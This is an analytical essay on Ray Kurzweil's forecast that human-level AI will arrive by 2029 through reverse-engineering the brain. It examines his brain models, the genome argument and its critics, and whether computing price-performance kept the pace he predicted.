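# Reverse-engineering the brain as the predicted path to human-level AI: Ray Kurzweil's 2029 forecast

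## What did Ray Kurzweil predict in 2005?

Ray Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is that computers will match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) also predicted how this would happen. Scientists would scan the human brain in increasing detail and work out how its parts operate, and engineers would build what they learned into software. Computers might instead meet the deadline by another method. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are large language models, neural networks trained to predict text at very large scale, and nobody built them from brain scans. As of December 2026, the deadline is still three years away.

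Kurzweil, an engineer born in New York in 1948, had by 2005 worked for about forty years in pattern recognition, the branch of computing that identifies letters, words or faces in messy data. He worked on machines that read print, speak text aloud and transcribe speech. In the book's prologue, he recalled that IBM brought out new computers every year through the 1960s, each cheaper and more powerful than the last. His theory of technology, the law of accelerating returns, extends that pattern to all information technologies. He claimed that they improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. On the book's website, he put the rate at a doubling about every year, or a factor of a thousand in ten years and a million in twenty.

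The book has about 650 pages and covers genetics, nanotechnology, life extension and the fate of the universe. The AI forecast is mostly in chapters 3 to 5, which cover, in turn, computing power, the brain, and what Kurzweil called strong AI.

### The chain of dates

Kurzweil summarized the forecast in a bulleted list on page 25. He wrote that brain scanning was among the technologies doubling in power each year, and that its tools had only just become good enough for serious work on decoding the brain. Researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected them to understand all of the regions within twenty years. Computers powerful enough to run such models would come sooner. Once both the hardware and the software existed, he predicted, a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a person and a machine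 and try to tell which is which.

| Claim | Deadline | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| The resolution of brain scanning, in space and in time, and its bandwidth double each year | Continuous from 2005 | About a thousandfold gain per decade |
| Supercomputers have the hardware to emulate human intelligence | End of the 2000s | A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) |
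| Devices the size of a personal computer have it too | End of the 2010s | The same 10¹⁶ cps for about $1,000 |
| Scientists understand in detail how all regions of the brain work | Within two decades, so about 2025 | Working models of every region that behave as the real regions do in experiments |
| Effective software models of human intelligence exist | Mid-2020s | Programs that reproduce human abilities, using what the models of the brain have taught |
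| Computers pass the Turing test | End of the 2020s | Judges cannot tell the machine from the person |

The hardware rows use calculations per second, Kurzweil's unit for comparing brains with machines. He estimated that reproducing the brain's functions takes 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) calculations per second. Those rows are easy to score, but the two below them are harder because Kurzweil never said how detailed a "detailed understanding" must be or what makes a software model "effective". The closest he came to a standard was to admire the models of his day for producing output that matched experiments on actual brains. He may not have meant the two rows as separate achievements, since on the website he combined them and expected "effective models for all of the brain" by the mid-2020s.

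That vagueness matters because the software is the largest step in the forecast. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of his reasoning by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI timelines, found that he argued for fast growth in understanding of the brain without measuring it in years or comparing it with the growth of hardware. Even if scanner resolution doubles every year, we may not know how many years a working theory will take. Kurzweil asserted that models follow quickly once the data are available. He told Computerworld soon after his book was published that scientists could turn data from a brain region into a detailed mathematical model "rather rapidly".

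The deadlines also vary slightly within the book. In chapter 5 Kurzweil expected models of all brain regions by the late 2020s, a few years after the date on page 25, and called this a conservative projection. In a radio interview for WNYC Studios he said that scientists would finish reverse-engineering the brain by 2029. In chapter 3 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ cps early in the 2010s, slightly later than on page 25. His chart shows personal computers reaching it only in 2025, but he moved that date up to about 2020 by counting specialised chips and the idle capacity of machines on the internet. He then allowed roughly another decade for the software. Where two dates conflict, it is probably fair to judge him by the later one. The choice makes little difference to his forecast for human-level AI, which stays at 2029 throughout.

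### What "human level" means

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across the range of human abilities, but writers set the threshold differently, and Kurzweil himself set more than one. His fullest definition, in chapter 4, says that "human levels" means all the varied ways in which people are intelligent, including musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, "physical motion through the world", and the ability to understand emotions and respond to them appropriately. He included movement because he regarded physical skill as a fundamental part of intelligence, and he pointed out that the cerebellum, which coordinates the muscles, holds more than half of the brain's neurons.

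This is a demanding standard, and the Turing test measures only part of it. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed the test in 1950, confined the conversation to text so that looks and voice would not count. A machine could therefore pass without being able to cross a room or pick up a cup. Kurzweil took passing as evidence of full human-level ability because he thought no trick would let a machine pass. It would have to convincingly emulate "the flexibility, subtlety, and suppleness of human intelligence". If he was wrong, and a machine can converse like a person while doing poorly or failing at other tasks, then the 2029 prediction contains an easier claim about the test and a harder one about human ability in general.

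Kurzweil also raised the question of which humans a machine has to match, asking whether human-level composing means Beethoven or the average person. He compared passing the Turing test to matching an average, educated adult, and expected machines to take longer to equal the best human in each field. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, had proposed a harder version of the test, in which the machine must pass for an elite scientist when questioned by another expert in the same field. Kurzweil expected machines to pass this version in some disciplines at about the time they passed Turing's, and in all disciplines only later. His definition of strong AI was inconsistent. The chapter containing these distinctions defines it as artificial intelligence that *exceeds* human intelligence, and dates it to around 2029, but on the website he defined it as AI at the human level.

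He was more specific about the skills he expected machines to master last. For his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had designed a cartoon of a man writing signs that name things only people can do, with discarded signs (playing master chess, recognising faces) on the floor. Of the signs still on the wall, Kurzweil considered reviewing a movie, holding a press conference and translating speech the most difficult. All three depend on understanding language, and he wrote that once machines could do them, they would have reached the level of the Turing test. Cleaning a house was also on the wall, but he thought people would probably consider machines capable of it in about ten years, well before the language tasks.

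Kurzweil also expected people to disagree about what counts as passing the Turing test, because Turing had left its rules loose. He predicted a period of premature claims that informed observers, probably including himself, would debunk, and thought a broad consensus would form only well after a machine had actually passed. He had by then spent months negotiating rules for a $20,000 bet with Mitch Kapor on the 2029 date. His caution is realistic, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because he could be right even if people still disagreed in 2029.

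### Reverse-engineering, emulation and uploading

Reverse-engineering a device means studying a finished example to work out how it works. Kurzweil compared this to an electrical engineer placing sensors at chosen points on a competitor's circuit board and following the signals until he can describe how the circuit works. For the brain, it means using scans, recordings and models to find its principles of operation, then applying those principles in programs. The programs need not resemble any one person's brain.

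For the same reason, Kurzweil said, nobody would have to copy every connection in the brain. There are on the order of a hundred trillion, but they are highly repetitive within a region. The genome encodes the basic wiring pattern of the cerebellum once, and that pattern repeats billions of times. A region may hold billions of neurons but only a limited number of neuron types. Researchers would scan enough of a region to understand its pattern, combine that with knowledge of how each type of neuron behaves, and write software that does the same job. The result would be a functional simulation, which reproduces what a region does without the detail inside each neuron.

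Whole brain emulation, by contrast, means simulating one particular brain, neuron by neuron, in enough detail that the simulation behaves as the original did. Uploading is whole brain emulation done to transfer a person into a computer. Kurzweil described it as capturing someone's entire personality, memory, skills and history. He estimated that it would need 10¹⁹ cps and 10¹⁸ bits of memory, compared with 10¹⁶ cps and 10¹³ bits for a machine that had human abilities without copying a particular person. Uploading would therefore need a thousand times the computing power and a hundred thousand times the memory. He also thought the scanning would be harder and would require nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, to travel through the brain's capillaries.

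Kurzweil therefore dated uploading later, to the end of the 2030s, and proposed a separate test for it, in which a judge who knows "Jane Smith" must be unable to tell the upload from the original. He also argued that uploading depended on the earlier project. Although one could in theory copy a brain without understanding it, he argued that in practice nobody would know which molecular details to record and which to ignore until a theory of the brain's operation had been proved. The proof would be a functional simulation of human intelligence that passes the ordinary Turing test, by 2029. In that passage, Kurzweil predicted the date and the route together, since the machine that meets the deadline is a product of brain research.

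Kurzweil's wording can obscure this. When he wrote on page 25 of hardware and software "to fully emulate human intelligence", he meant matching what people can do, and he was using the lower hardware figure, for functional simulation. Readers who take "emulate" to mean copying a brain will think he promised a digitised brain by 2029. An interviewer on the website could give the same impression by asking whether, once the models exist, "we'll just copy a human brain into a supercomputer". Kurzweil answered that scientists would by then understand the brain's methods, and that the main consequence would be more techniques for building artificial intelligence.

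Reverse-engineering the brain was Kurzweil's main route to human-level AI, but his "toolkit" also included other methods. He wrote in chapter 5 that engineers would use some tools taken directly from the brain, some only inspired by it, and some developed independently of the brain over decades of AI research. He called tapping the brain's own blueprint "the most compelling scenario for mastering the software of intelligence" and considered the insights from it the most important addition to the toolkit.

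### 2029 and 2045

The Singularity of the title is a separate, later event, which Kurzweil predicted for 2045. He used the word for a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", after which technology would advance too quickly for unaided people to follow. On the website, he called the arrival of machines with human-level intelligence "just the precursor".

He got to 2045 by multiplying computing power per dollar by annual spending. He estimated that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ cps and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computation. That is a billion times $1,000, so a year's new machines would perform at least 10²⁶ cps, roughly his figure for all living human brains together. He did not think that would be transformative enough. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps, and a year's new machines would have a billion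 times the capacity of the human race.

AI Impacts objected that this threshold looks arbitrary, because it is unclear why a billionfold increase in the world's thinking capacity would be disruptive when a yearly doubling in the early 2030s would not. The closest Kurzweil came to an answer was an argument about skill. He suggested that a hundred people from a shopping mall, asked to improve human intelligence, would not get far even if they could think faster and remember more, and that a machine that had just passed the Turing test would be in much the same position. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, but machines would need time to acquire that kind of expertise, so Kurzweil described the 2030s as a period of consolidation. On his account, a computer could pass the test in 2029 without a sudden explosion of intelligence in 2030.

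## How was studying the brain supposed to produce human-level AI?

In chapter 4 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that AI engineers had invented their own methods and borrowed little from the brain, mainly because they lacked the tools to model human thought in detail. He expected better brain scanners to change that. Researchers would use the new data to build working models of each brain region, and would learn the brain's general principles from those models. Engineers would then use the principles to build machines that learn, and would educate them partly by giving them human writing to read. Kurzweil had made an earlier version of this case in his 2002 essay "A Wager on the Turing Test", which explained why he expected to win his bet with Kapor.

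Only some of these steps required anyone to scan a brain.

| Step | What Kurzweil expected | Did it need brain scans? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Instruments record the wiring and activity of the brain, eventually neuron by neuron | Yes |
| Modelling | Researchers write software that behaves as each region does | Yes, or equally detailed data from electrodes, tissue and behaviour |
| Finding principles | Researchers work out from the models which methods the brain uses | Indirectly, through the models |
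| Building | Engineers put those methods into self-organising systems, which adjust themselves to data | Only for the borrowed methods, since self-organising systems already existed |
| Education | The machines learn from examples, from teachers and from text | No |

### From scans to models

Kurzweil acknowledged that the scanners of 2005 were too crude to reverse-engineer the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the most common method, tracks oxygen in the blood. It could pick out details one to three millimetres across, but not single neurons, and it lagged events by up to a few seconds. Magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, could separate events a thousandth of a second apart but blurred together anything within about a centimetre. Kurzweil compared researchers using these tools to someone trying to understand a computer by placing magnetic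 sensors around it. That person might notice that one circuit board becomes busy whenever the computer updates a database, but would not learn how the board works.

Scanners could capture finer detail in dead brains. A machine at Texas A&M University could image a whole mouse brain in slices, at a resolution of 250 nanometres, in about a month. The slices preserve the brain's wiring but not its activity. To capture both, Kurzweil relied on the nanobots he also wanted to use for uploading (page 163). He expected them in the 2020s, with billions of them sending out their readings by radio.

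The cells lining the brain's capillaries fit together so tightly that they keep most substances out of the brain, and a nanobot small enough to slip between them would be too small to do much. One of Kurzweil's solutions was a nanobot that stays in the bloodstream and pushes a very thin arm through the capillary wall. Almost every neuron lies within two or three cell-widths of a capillary, so the arm would need to reach only about 0.05 millimetres. The design may be sound, but nobody had built such a device, and Kurzweil was relying on it to complete the scanning.

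His evidence for the modelling step was better, because some models already existed. He relied most on a model of human hearing by Lloyd Watts, a neuroscientist at a company called Audience (page 183). Watts's software followed sound from the ear into the brain. It began with the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies, and reproduced many of its peculiarities, such as its greater sensitivity to some frequencies and the way it compresses loud sounds so that people can hear both a whisper and a shout. The next stage modelled the cochlear nucleus, where different types of cell respond to features such as sudden changes and sharp edges in the spectrum. Later stages compared a sound's arrival time and loudness at each ear, which is how people tell where it comes from.

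Watts's software ran in real time and had five parallel pathways, with the signal at each stage represented much as it is in the brain. It was a functional simulation that did not model individual neurons. When he attached it to a speech recogniser, it could pick out one speaker from background noise, and Kurzweil wrote that automated systems had not been able to do this before.

*Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (Watts, 2007) describes how Watts's team modelled the auditory pathway one component at a time between 1998 and 2002. Eight leading auditory neuroscientists helped, and the team checked each model with the people who had done the original research. Watts thought a realistic model of the whole pathway might be ready between 2015 and 2020, after a decade of work by a large, well-funded team. The company's product, a noise suppressor for mobile phones, departed from biology where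 the market required it. It used ordinary digital code instead of the spikes that brains use to signal. It also had an added stage to rebuild the voice, because a telephone has to produce sound and the brain never turns its results back into sound. *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway* (Watts, 2012) reports that the product supported a viable business by 2010.

Kurzweil could fairly cite this as proof that researchers can turn knowledge of a brain region into useful software. It is weaker evidence that they could soon do the same for the whole brain. Watts recommended starting at the sense organs, which scientists understand best, and working inwards. The early stages of hearing are therefore among the easier cases, yet after four years experts had not finished modeling even that one sense. For vision, Kurzweil reported preliminary models of two areas and said that 36 others remained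 (page 185). He also discussed spindle cells, large neurons that are active during strong emotions. He thought it would be difficult to work out exactly how they operate before researchers had better models of the many regions they connect to.

The other models in the chapter also have limits. Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and colleagues at the University of Texas simulated part of the cerebellum with more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, the junctions between neurons. They tested it on a classic learning experiment in which a person hears a tone just before a puff of air hits the eyelid. After one or two hundred trials the person blinks at the tone alone, and after many tones without a puff the habit fades. The simulation learned and unlearned in roughly the same way. When the team deleted parts of it, the results resembled those from rabbits with damage to the same region. The match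 is impressive, but it came after the researchers had tuned a variety of parameters, and the real cerebellum has about 50 billion neurons by Kurzweil's count. He wrote that enlarging the simulation would not be difficult.

Ted Berger and colleagues at the University of Southern California studied the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form long-term memories. They stimulated slices of rat hippocampus with electrical signals millions of times, recorded which output followed each input, and put a mathematical model of the relationship on a chip. They hoped the chip could one day replace damaged tissue. Such a chip could work perfectly without anyone learning much about memory, because its model only has to match inputs to outputs. Kurzweil, however, tended to assume that building a model would lead to finding the underlying principles.

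These three groups got their data from studies of cells, animals, tissue slices and human hearing, not from the scanners whose yearly improvement Kurzweil charted. Scanner resolution could double every year without speeding up that kind of laboratory work.

### From models to machines that learn

Kurzweil expected the brain's principles to be much simpler than its tissue. He pointed out that a few laws of thermodynamics predict a gas's temperature and pressure very well, even though nobody could calculate the path of every molecule. He made the same point about the pancreas, whose regulation of insulin is easier to describe than everything that goes on in one of its cells. He thought the same would be true of brain regions, so researchers would have to study the neurons carefully first but could then leave out most of the detail.

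His best example of such a principle is a child catching a fly ball. The child's brain seems to translate the ball's movement across the field of view directly into movements of the arms and legs. This shortcut avoids calculating the ball's path in three dimensions and the movements needed to meet it, which would require solving several sets of differential equations. Alexandre Pouget and Lawrence Snyder had described mathematical functions that could perform this translation, and models of the cerebellum suggested that its circuits could learn them through practice. An engineer could use the same shortcut in a robot without simulating neurons.

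The machines would be self-organising systems, which start with a general structure and partly random settings and adjust those settings as they receive data. At one of Kurzweil's companies, engineers played thousands of hours of recorded speech to a computer and corrected its errors until it recognised words well. He believed the brain learns in a broadly similar way, so he expected the brain's methods to fit easily into this kind of software.

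This part of the plan had a long history and drew little on brain scanning. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simplified mathematical neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. Their work led to connectionism, the approach to AI that trains networks of simple units on examples instead of writing rules. The field revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, which adjusts the strength of every connection after each training trial to bring the network closer to the right answer. Kurzweil pointed out that brains probably cannot learn this way, because they do not appear to have the backward connections it would need, but that it still solved a wide range of pattern-recognition problems on computers.

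He still thought that engineers needed more from the brain. In chapter 5 he wrote that reverse-engineering would add many "new, biologically inspired, self-organizing techniques" to the ones they had. He offered no test for whether the existing techniques might be enough, given more data and faster computers. The case for scanning depends on this, because if they were enough, engineers could educate their machines without scanning the brain first.

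Kurzweil had found educating a machine "the most challenging and important part of the engineering" in his own pattern-recognition work. People take about twenty years to get a basic education, but he thought a machine might need only a few weeks. Only one machine would have to learn each skill, because the others could copy the result, just as his customers had installed speech software that was already trained. For teaching material, he pointed to the growing store of human knowledge online, where engineers later found much of the text for training large language models. But he listed mastery of language among the skills that machines would gain once the brain project was complete. He seems to have expected them to understand language first, using methods taken from the brain, and then to read for knowledge.

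### The aircraft objection

Engineers learned to fly without copying birds, an obvious counterexample to this plan that Kurzweil raised himself. In chapter 4 he used aircraft and chess programs to illustrate the "top-down" engineering behind most technology. Chess programs search through enormous trees of possible moves, whereas human players recognise patterns. In chapter 5 he compared early AI researchers to aviation engineers, because neither group had reverse-engineered nature.

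Kurzweil set the objection aside, arguing that technology was beginning to imitate nature as the tools for studying it improved. He also called the brain the best available example of an intelligent process. It had evolved over billions of years, and anyone with the right instruments could now inspect it. He joked that nobody had yet copyrighted or patented its contents.

This explains why engineers might start to copy the brain, but not why copying it would be faster than continuing without doing so. The history of flight also fits his explanation badly. If engineers ignored nature only when they could not see how it works, they would have copied birds, which anyone could watch and dissect. They built fixed wings and propellers instead, because those were easier to make and worked better with engines.

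Elsewhere in chapter 5, Kurzweil supported his case with aviation, crediting the whole industry to Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of moving air to its pressure. Engineers had understood a subtle effect, then concentrated and amplified it until it could lift an aeroplane, and he expected them to do the same with the principles of intelligence. This is a good argument for looking for principles, but Bernoulli's principle came from eighteenth-century work on fluids, and finding it didn't require studying birds. The principles of intelligence might likewise come from mathematics, or from trial and error on computers.

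One of Kurzweil's own examples supports this possibility. In chapter 4 he described Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, as reverse-engineering the way the retina and the early visual areas process images. But in a note to chapter 3, he wrote that Moravec had developed the mathematics of his robot vision independently of biological models, and that the similarities to biology were noticed only afterwards.

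There was also some evidence that brain research could help AI. In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) recalled a conversation with Tomaso Poggio, who led vision research at MIT and had doubted that AI researchers would learn anything from the brain. Poggio told him that new findings about the early visual cortex had greatly improved his group's computer simulations, and that at first the group did not understand why. Poggio might have put it more cautiously, but if Kurzweil's account is accurate, brain research had given engineers a method they would not have thought of. In the same talk, Kurzweil spoke of getting "some tips" from the brain, which is a much easier goal than understanding every region of it.

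### The genome argument

Many people thought the brain was too complicated for anyone to reverse-engineer. Kurzweil replied mainly by pointing to the size of the human genome, which contains the inherited instructions for building the body, including the brain. The genome has about three billion base pairs, the chemical "letters" of DNA. Each pair is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce it to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He thought that slightly more than half of this information describes the brain, and that counting the chemical markers and cell machinery that control the genes would not change the order of magnitude.

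Kurzweil put the contents of a mature brain at about 10¹⁸ bits, while the compressed genome is under 10⁹ bits, so the brain contains roughly a billion times as much information as the genome. The additional information must come from the brain's development and from a person's experience of the world.

With Kurzweil's lower estimate of 10¹³ bits, for functional simulation, the ratio is about ten thousand instead of a billion. Some of the extra information is not knowledge. Kurzweil wrote that a newborn's neurons have mostly random links, only some of which survive to age two. Recording a random pattern exactly takes many bits, even if the pattern does nothing useful. But on any of these figures, a fairly short set of instructions leads to a brain that can learn the rest, and Kurzweil concluded that engineers might be able to write something of similar length.

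The argument became notorious in August 2010, after Kurzweil repeated it at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. A press report said he expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain by 2020. It also gave a new version of the calculation, in which the genome compresses to 50 million bytes, half of that describes the brain, and those 25 million bytes amount to about a million lines of code. PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, replied with a furious blog post, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argued that the design of the brain is not in the genome at all. The genome holds a set of molecular tools and some rules for when to use them. The brain takes shape as billions of cells use those tools while responding to one another and to their surroundings, and biologists understood only a tiny part of that process.

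Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein with 184 amino acids. On Kurzweil's figures, the code for it would shrink to about 12 bytes, but those bytes don't show what RHEB does. It helps control how cells grow and multiply by acting on other proteins, which biologists learned by changing one protein at a time and measuring the effect on the rest. Myers said that to get from the genome to a brain, a programmer would have to simulate all of development, with thousands of such proteins interacting in every cell. He complained that scientists could not even predict how a protein folds from its sequence. AI programs have since become very good at that, but protein shapes are only a small part of what a simulation of development would need.

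Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades, not one, and had never proposed to decode the brain from the genome. He said he had used the genome only to put a limit on the design's complexity, in reply to people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. Chapter 4 of the book supports him on the genome. There he expects researchers to learn how the brain works by scanning and modelling it, and he uses the genome only to argue that the task is manageable. Much of Myers's first post therefore attacks a plan that Kurzweil did not have.

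Myers attacked the limit itself in a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He argued that if a small seed starts a process that keeps taking in information, the size of the seed does not cap the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that all the operating systems and games that run on it must be simple. Myers's point is correct, but Kurzweil had already accepted most of it. His limit applied to the starting design, and he said that the finished brain was about a billion times more complex. In Myers's comparison, the starting design is the processor, and Kurzweil expected education to supply the software.

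The objection that the processor and the software cannot be separated is harder to answer. Kurzweil had written in his reply that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella responded in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that there is no such thing as a brain that has not interacted with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. On this view, the environment helps build the brain as well as filling it with knowledge, and the genome is only part of the design.

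Novella and Myers also disputed Kurzweil's claim that the wiring within a region is highly repetitive. Kurzweil replied that the cerebellum contains about ten billion copies of one module and the cortex a billion copies of a more complicated one. Myers pointed out that neurons of the same type differ in shape and connections, and that these differences matter. Novella added that each copy of a module connects to the rest of the brain in its own way. He thought Kurzweil might be right about the primary visual cortex, which is laid out like a grid, but saw no reason to expect the same of the regions that handle abstract thought. Kurzweil's gas analogy has the same weakness, because it depends on gas molecules being interchangeable.

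I think a weaker form of Kurzweil's argument survives. A compressed file is useful only with the program that unpacks it, and the genome's unpacking program is the chemistry of a living cell inside a growing body. An embryo already has that chemistry, but a programmer would have to simulate it or find a different short description that works without it. Such a description may well exist. The human brain proves that a learner can grow from a small amount of inherited information, and it would be surprising if biology had found the only compact design. Myers gave no reason to think that the starting design must be trillions of lines long.

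But the genome argument is just as encouraging for AI research that doesn't study the brain. If a short program can learn most of what an adult knows, engineers might find one by scanning brains, or they might find a different one by experimenting with networks and training data.

Kurzweil's figures for the genome also don't help with the date. There are 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 25 million bytes, so nobody could find the right one by trying them all, and knowing that an answer is short does not tell us how long people will need to discover it. Myers complained, much as AI Impacts did, that Kurzweil's exponential growth in understanding had no measured starting point. Novella suggested that the problem might get harder as fast as the tools improve. He considered the genome an ideal case for Kurzweil because the last tenth had been about as difficult to sequence as the first, whereas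 each advance in understanding the brain had uncovered further layers of complexity. His other example was speech recognition, which he said was improving more and more slowly. Speech recognition later became very accurate, which weakens that example. He could still be right about the brain, and the genome figures don't show whether he is.

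## Where did the year 2029 come from, and did the computing trend hold?

Kurzweil chose the year 2029 before he made his full case for reverse-engineering the brain. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, traces the prediction to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes the future in snapshots of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In a dialogue set in 2019, a woman who has just judged a Turing test says that the computer lost, although she needed about twenty minutes to be fairly sure. In the 2029 snapshot, computers appear to be passing versions of the test, though some people still dispute the result.

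Kurzweil's forecast is in ten-year steps, so it is not precise to the year. Taken literally, it puts the first pass somewhere in the 2020s, and 2029 is the next year for which he described the world.

The 1999 book already outlined the brain route. Kurzweil suggested freezing a recently dead brain, scanning it one thin slice at a time, and using the wiring patterns to design artificial neural networks. But he expected researchers to have decoded fewer than half of the brain's specialised regions by 2029. Six years later, he expected them to understand every region in the 2020s. He had more than doubled the brain science he expected by 2029 but kept that year as his date for human-level AI, so he probably never based the date on an estimate of how long the science would take.

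### How much computing does a brain do?

Kurzweil did estimate the hardware. In 1999 he multiplied three numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He thought this estimate was high, since others were ten to a thousand times lower. In 1997, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips performed about 2 × 10⁹ such calculations per second. If that capacity doubled every year, 23 doublings would bring it to roughly the brain's level by 2020. He expected supercomputers to reach that level around 2010. An ordinary $1,000 computer, which is less suited to this kind of repetitive arithmetic, would take until 2025.

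In 2005 Kurzweil reached nearly the same number by a different method. He took parts of the nervous system that researchers had already imitated in software, noted how much computing the software needed, and scaled the result up to a whole brain.

| What the software imitated | Computing it needed | How Kurzweil scaled it up | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of edges and motion in the retina (Moravec) | 10⁹ instructions per second | The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as this tissue | About 10¹⁴ |
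| Locating sounds (Watts) | 10¹¹ cps | The regions involved hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons | About 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum (University of Texas) | 10⁸ cps | The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons | About 10¹⁵ |

Kurzweil then rounded up to 10¹⁶ cps to be safe. He took the agreement between the three estimates as a sign that they were about right. However, all three come from the senses and the control of movement, not language or planning. If the brain regions that handle language and planning work differently, the three estimates could agree and still be wrong.

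Kurzweil's 2005 book repeats the 1999 multiplication as a step towards a higher figure. If 10¹⁴ connections can each reset in five thousandths of a second, the brain handles about 10¹⁶ signals between neurons every second. Kurzweil allowed about a thousand calculations per signal to account for what happens inside the branches of each neuron, which gave 10¹⁹ calculations per second. This was his figure for uploading and the upper bound of his estimates.

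Kurzweil argued that errors in these figures would hardly matter. If he had underestimated the brain's capacity by a factor of a thousand, he wrote, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. The length of the delay depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings in computing per dollar, which would take about thirteen years at one doubling every sixteen months, or about twenty-five years at one every two and a half years.

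### Why hardware did most of the dating

Kurzweil supported his date for $1,000 hardware with charts and arithmetic, but he had no similar calculation for the extra decade he allowed for software.

AI Impacts noticed that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years, and concluded that he based his 2045 date for the Singularity largely on extrapolating hardware. His 2029 claims, it added, appear to have the same basis. It also suggested that settling the dispute over software would require better measures of progress in neuroscience.

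The computing trend therefore has to support most of the forecast's timing. It is also much easier to check.

### Did computing get cheaper on schedule?

In 2005 Kurzweil claimed that computing power per dollar was doubling about every year and that the rate was rising. In his 1999 book, he wrote that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

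Some of his projections assumed an even faster pace. His chart showed a $1,000 computer rising from a little over 10⁹ cps in 2005 to 10¹⁶ in 2025, which requires a doubling every ten or eleven months. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that a dollar bought a billion times more computation than in his student days, and that "we'll do it again in the next 25 years". That would take thirty doublings, or one every ten months.

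Kurzweil's later figures are lower. In his 2024 book, he says that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is about 13.5 doublings in some 18 years, or one every sixteen months, which is also the rate he gives a few pages later. Eighteen yearly doublings would have multiplied computing per dollar by about 262,000. The gain he reports was 23 times smaller, which put the trend about six years behind. He nevertheless concluded that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

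An 11,200-fold improvement is still enormous, and few people in 2005 would have predicted it. But even if we accept Kurzweil's numbers, the rate of doubling fell, whereas he had claimed it would rise.

Independent researchers have generally found slower growth than Kurzweil did. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, collected prices and speeds for 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs are chips that perform many simple calculations at once, and most AI developers train their systems on them. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years overall, every 2.07 years among the GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years among the GPUs that offered the best value in each month. The last figure seems the fairest comparison with Kurzweil's chart of the best machines.

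Even before 2005, the evidence for a yearly doubling was weak. In 2001, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that performance per dollar doubled every 1.6 years, according to Epoch AI's review of earlier work.

More recent data show a somewhat faster pace. Epoch AI also estimated that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

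In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo and Fleming (2026) found that speed doubled every 1.43 years for calculations with 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. Release prices doubled about every five years, so performance per dollar doubled roughly every 2 years for 16-bit calculations and every 2.5 years for 32-bit ones. Memory size and bandwidth improved more slowly, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Chips often wait for data, so their listed speeds probably overstate how much useful work they do.

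| Source and measure | Doubling time | Gain over 18 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, the rate he stated in 2005 | 1 year | 262,000 times |
| Kurzweil, the gain he reported in 2024 | 16 months | 11,200 times |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | About 1,500 times |
| Del Sozzo and Fleming, 16-bit speed, adjusted for price | About 2 years | About 500 times |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in AI research, 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | About 415 times |
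| Epoch AI, all 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | About 160 times |

Part of the gap between 11,200 and the lower figures arises because Kurzweil's chart covers different kinds of machine and uses the best value available at each date, whereas the GPU studies cover only one kind of chip. Number formats also contribute, because a chip can do more calculations per second if each one uses fewer digits, and neural networks still work well with less precision. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) puts the extra gain from this kind of specialisation at up to tenfold. Multiplying the 415 in the table by ten gives about 4,000, which is much closer to Kurzweil's 11,200.

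The same paper also has some evidence in Kurzweil's favor, reporting that consumer prices for Intel's processors fell by 42% a year between 2004 and 2013. On that price fall alone, a dollar would buy twice as much about every fifteen months. His figure of sixteen months may therefore be fair for some products and periods, but the yearly doubling looks wrong for the period as a whole.

### The supercomputer and the $1,000 computer

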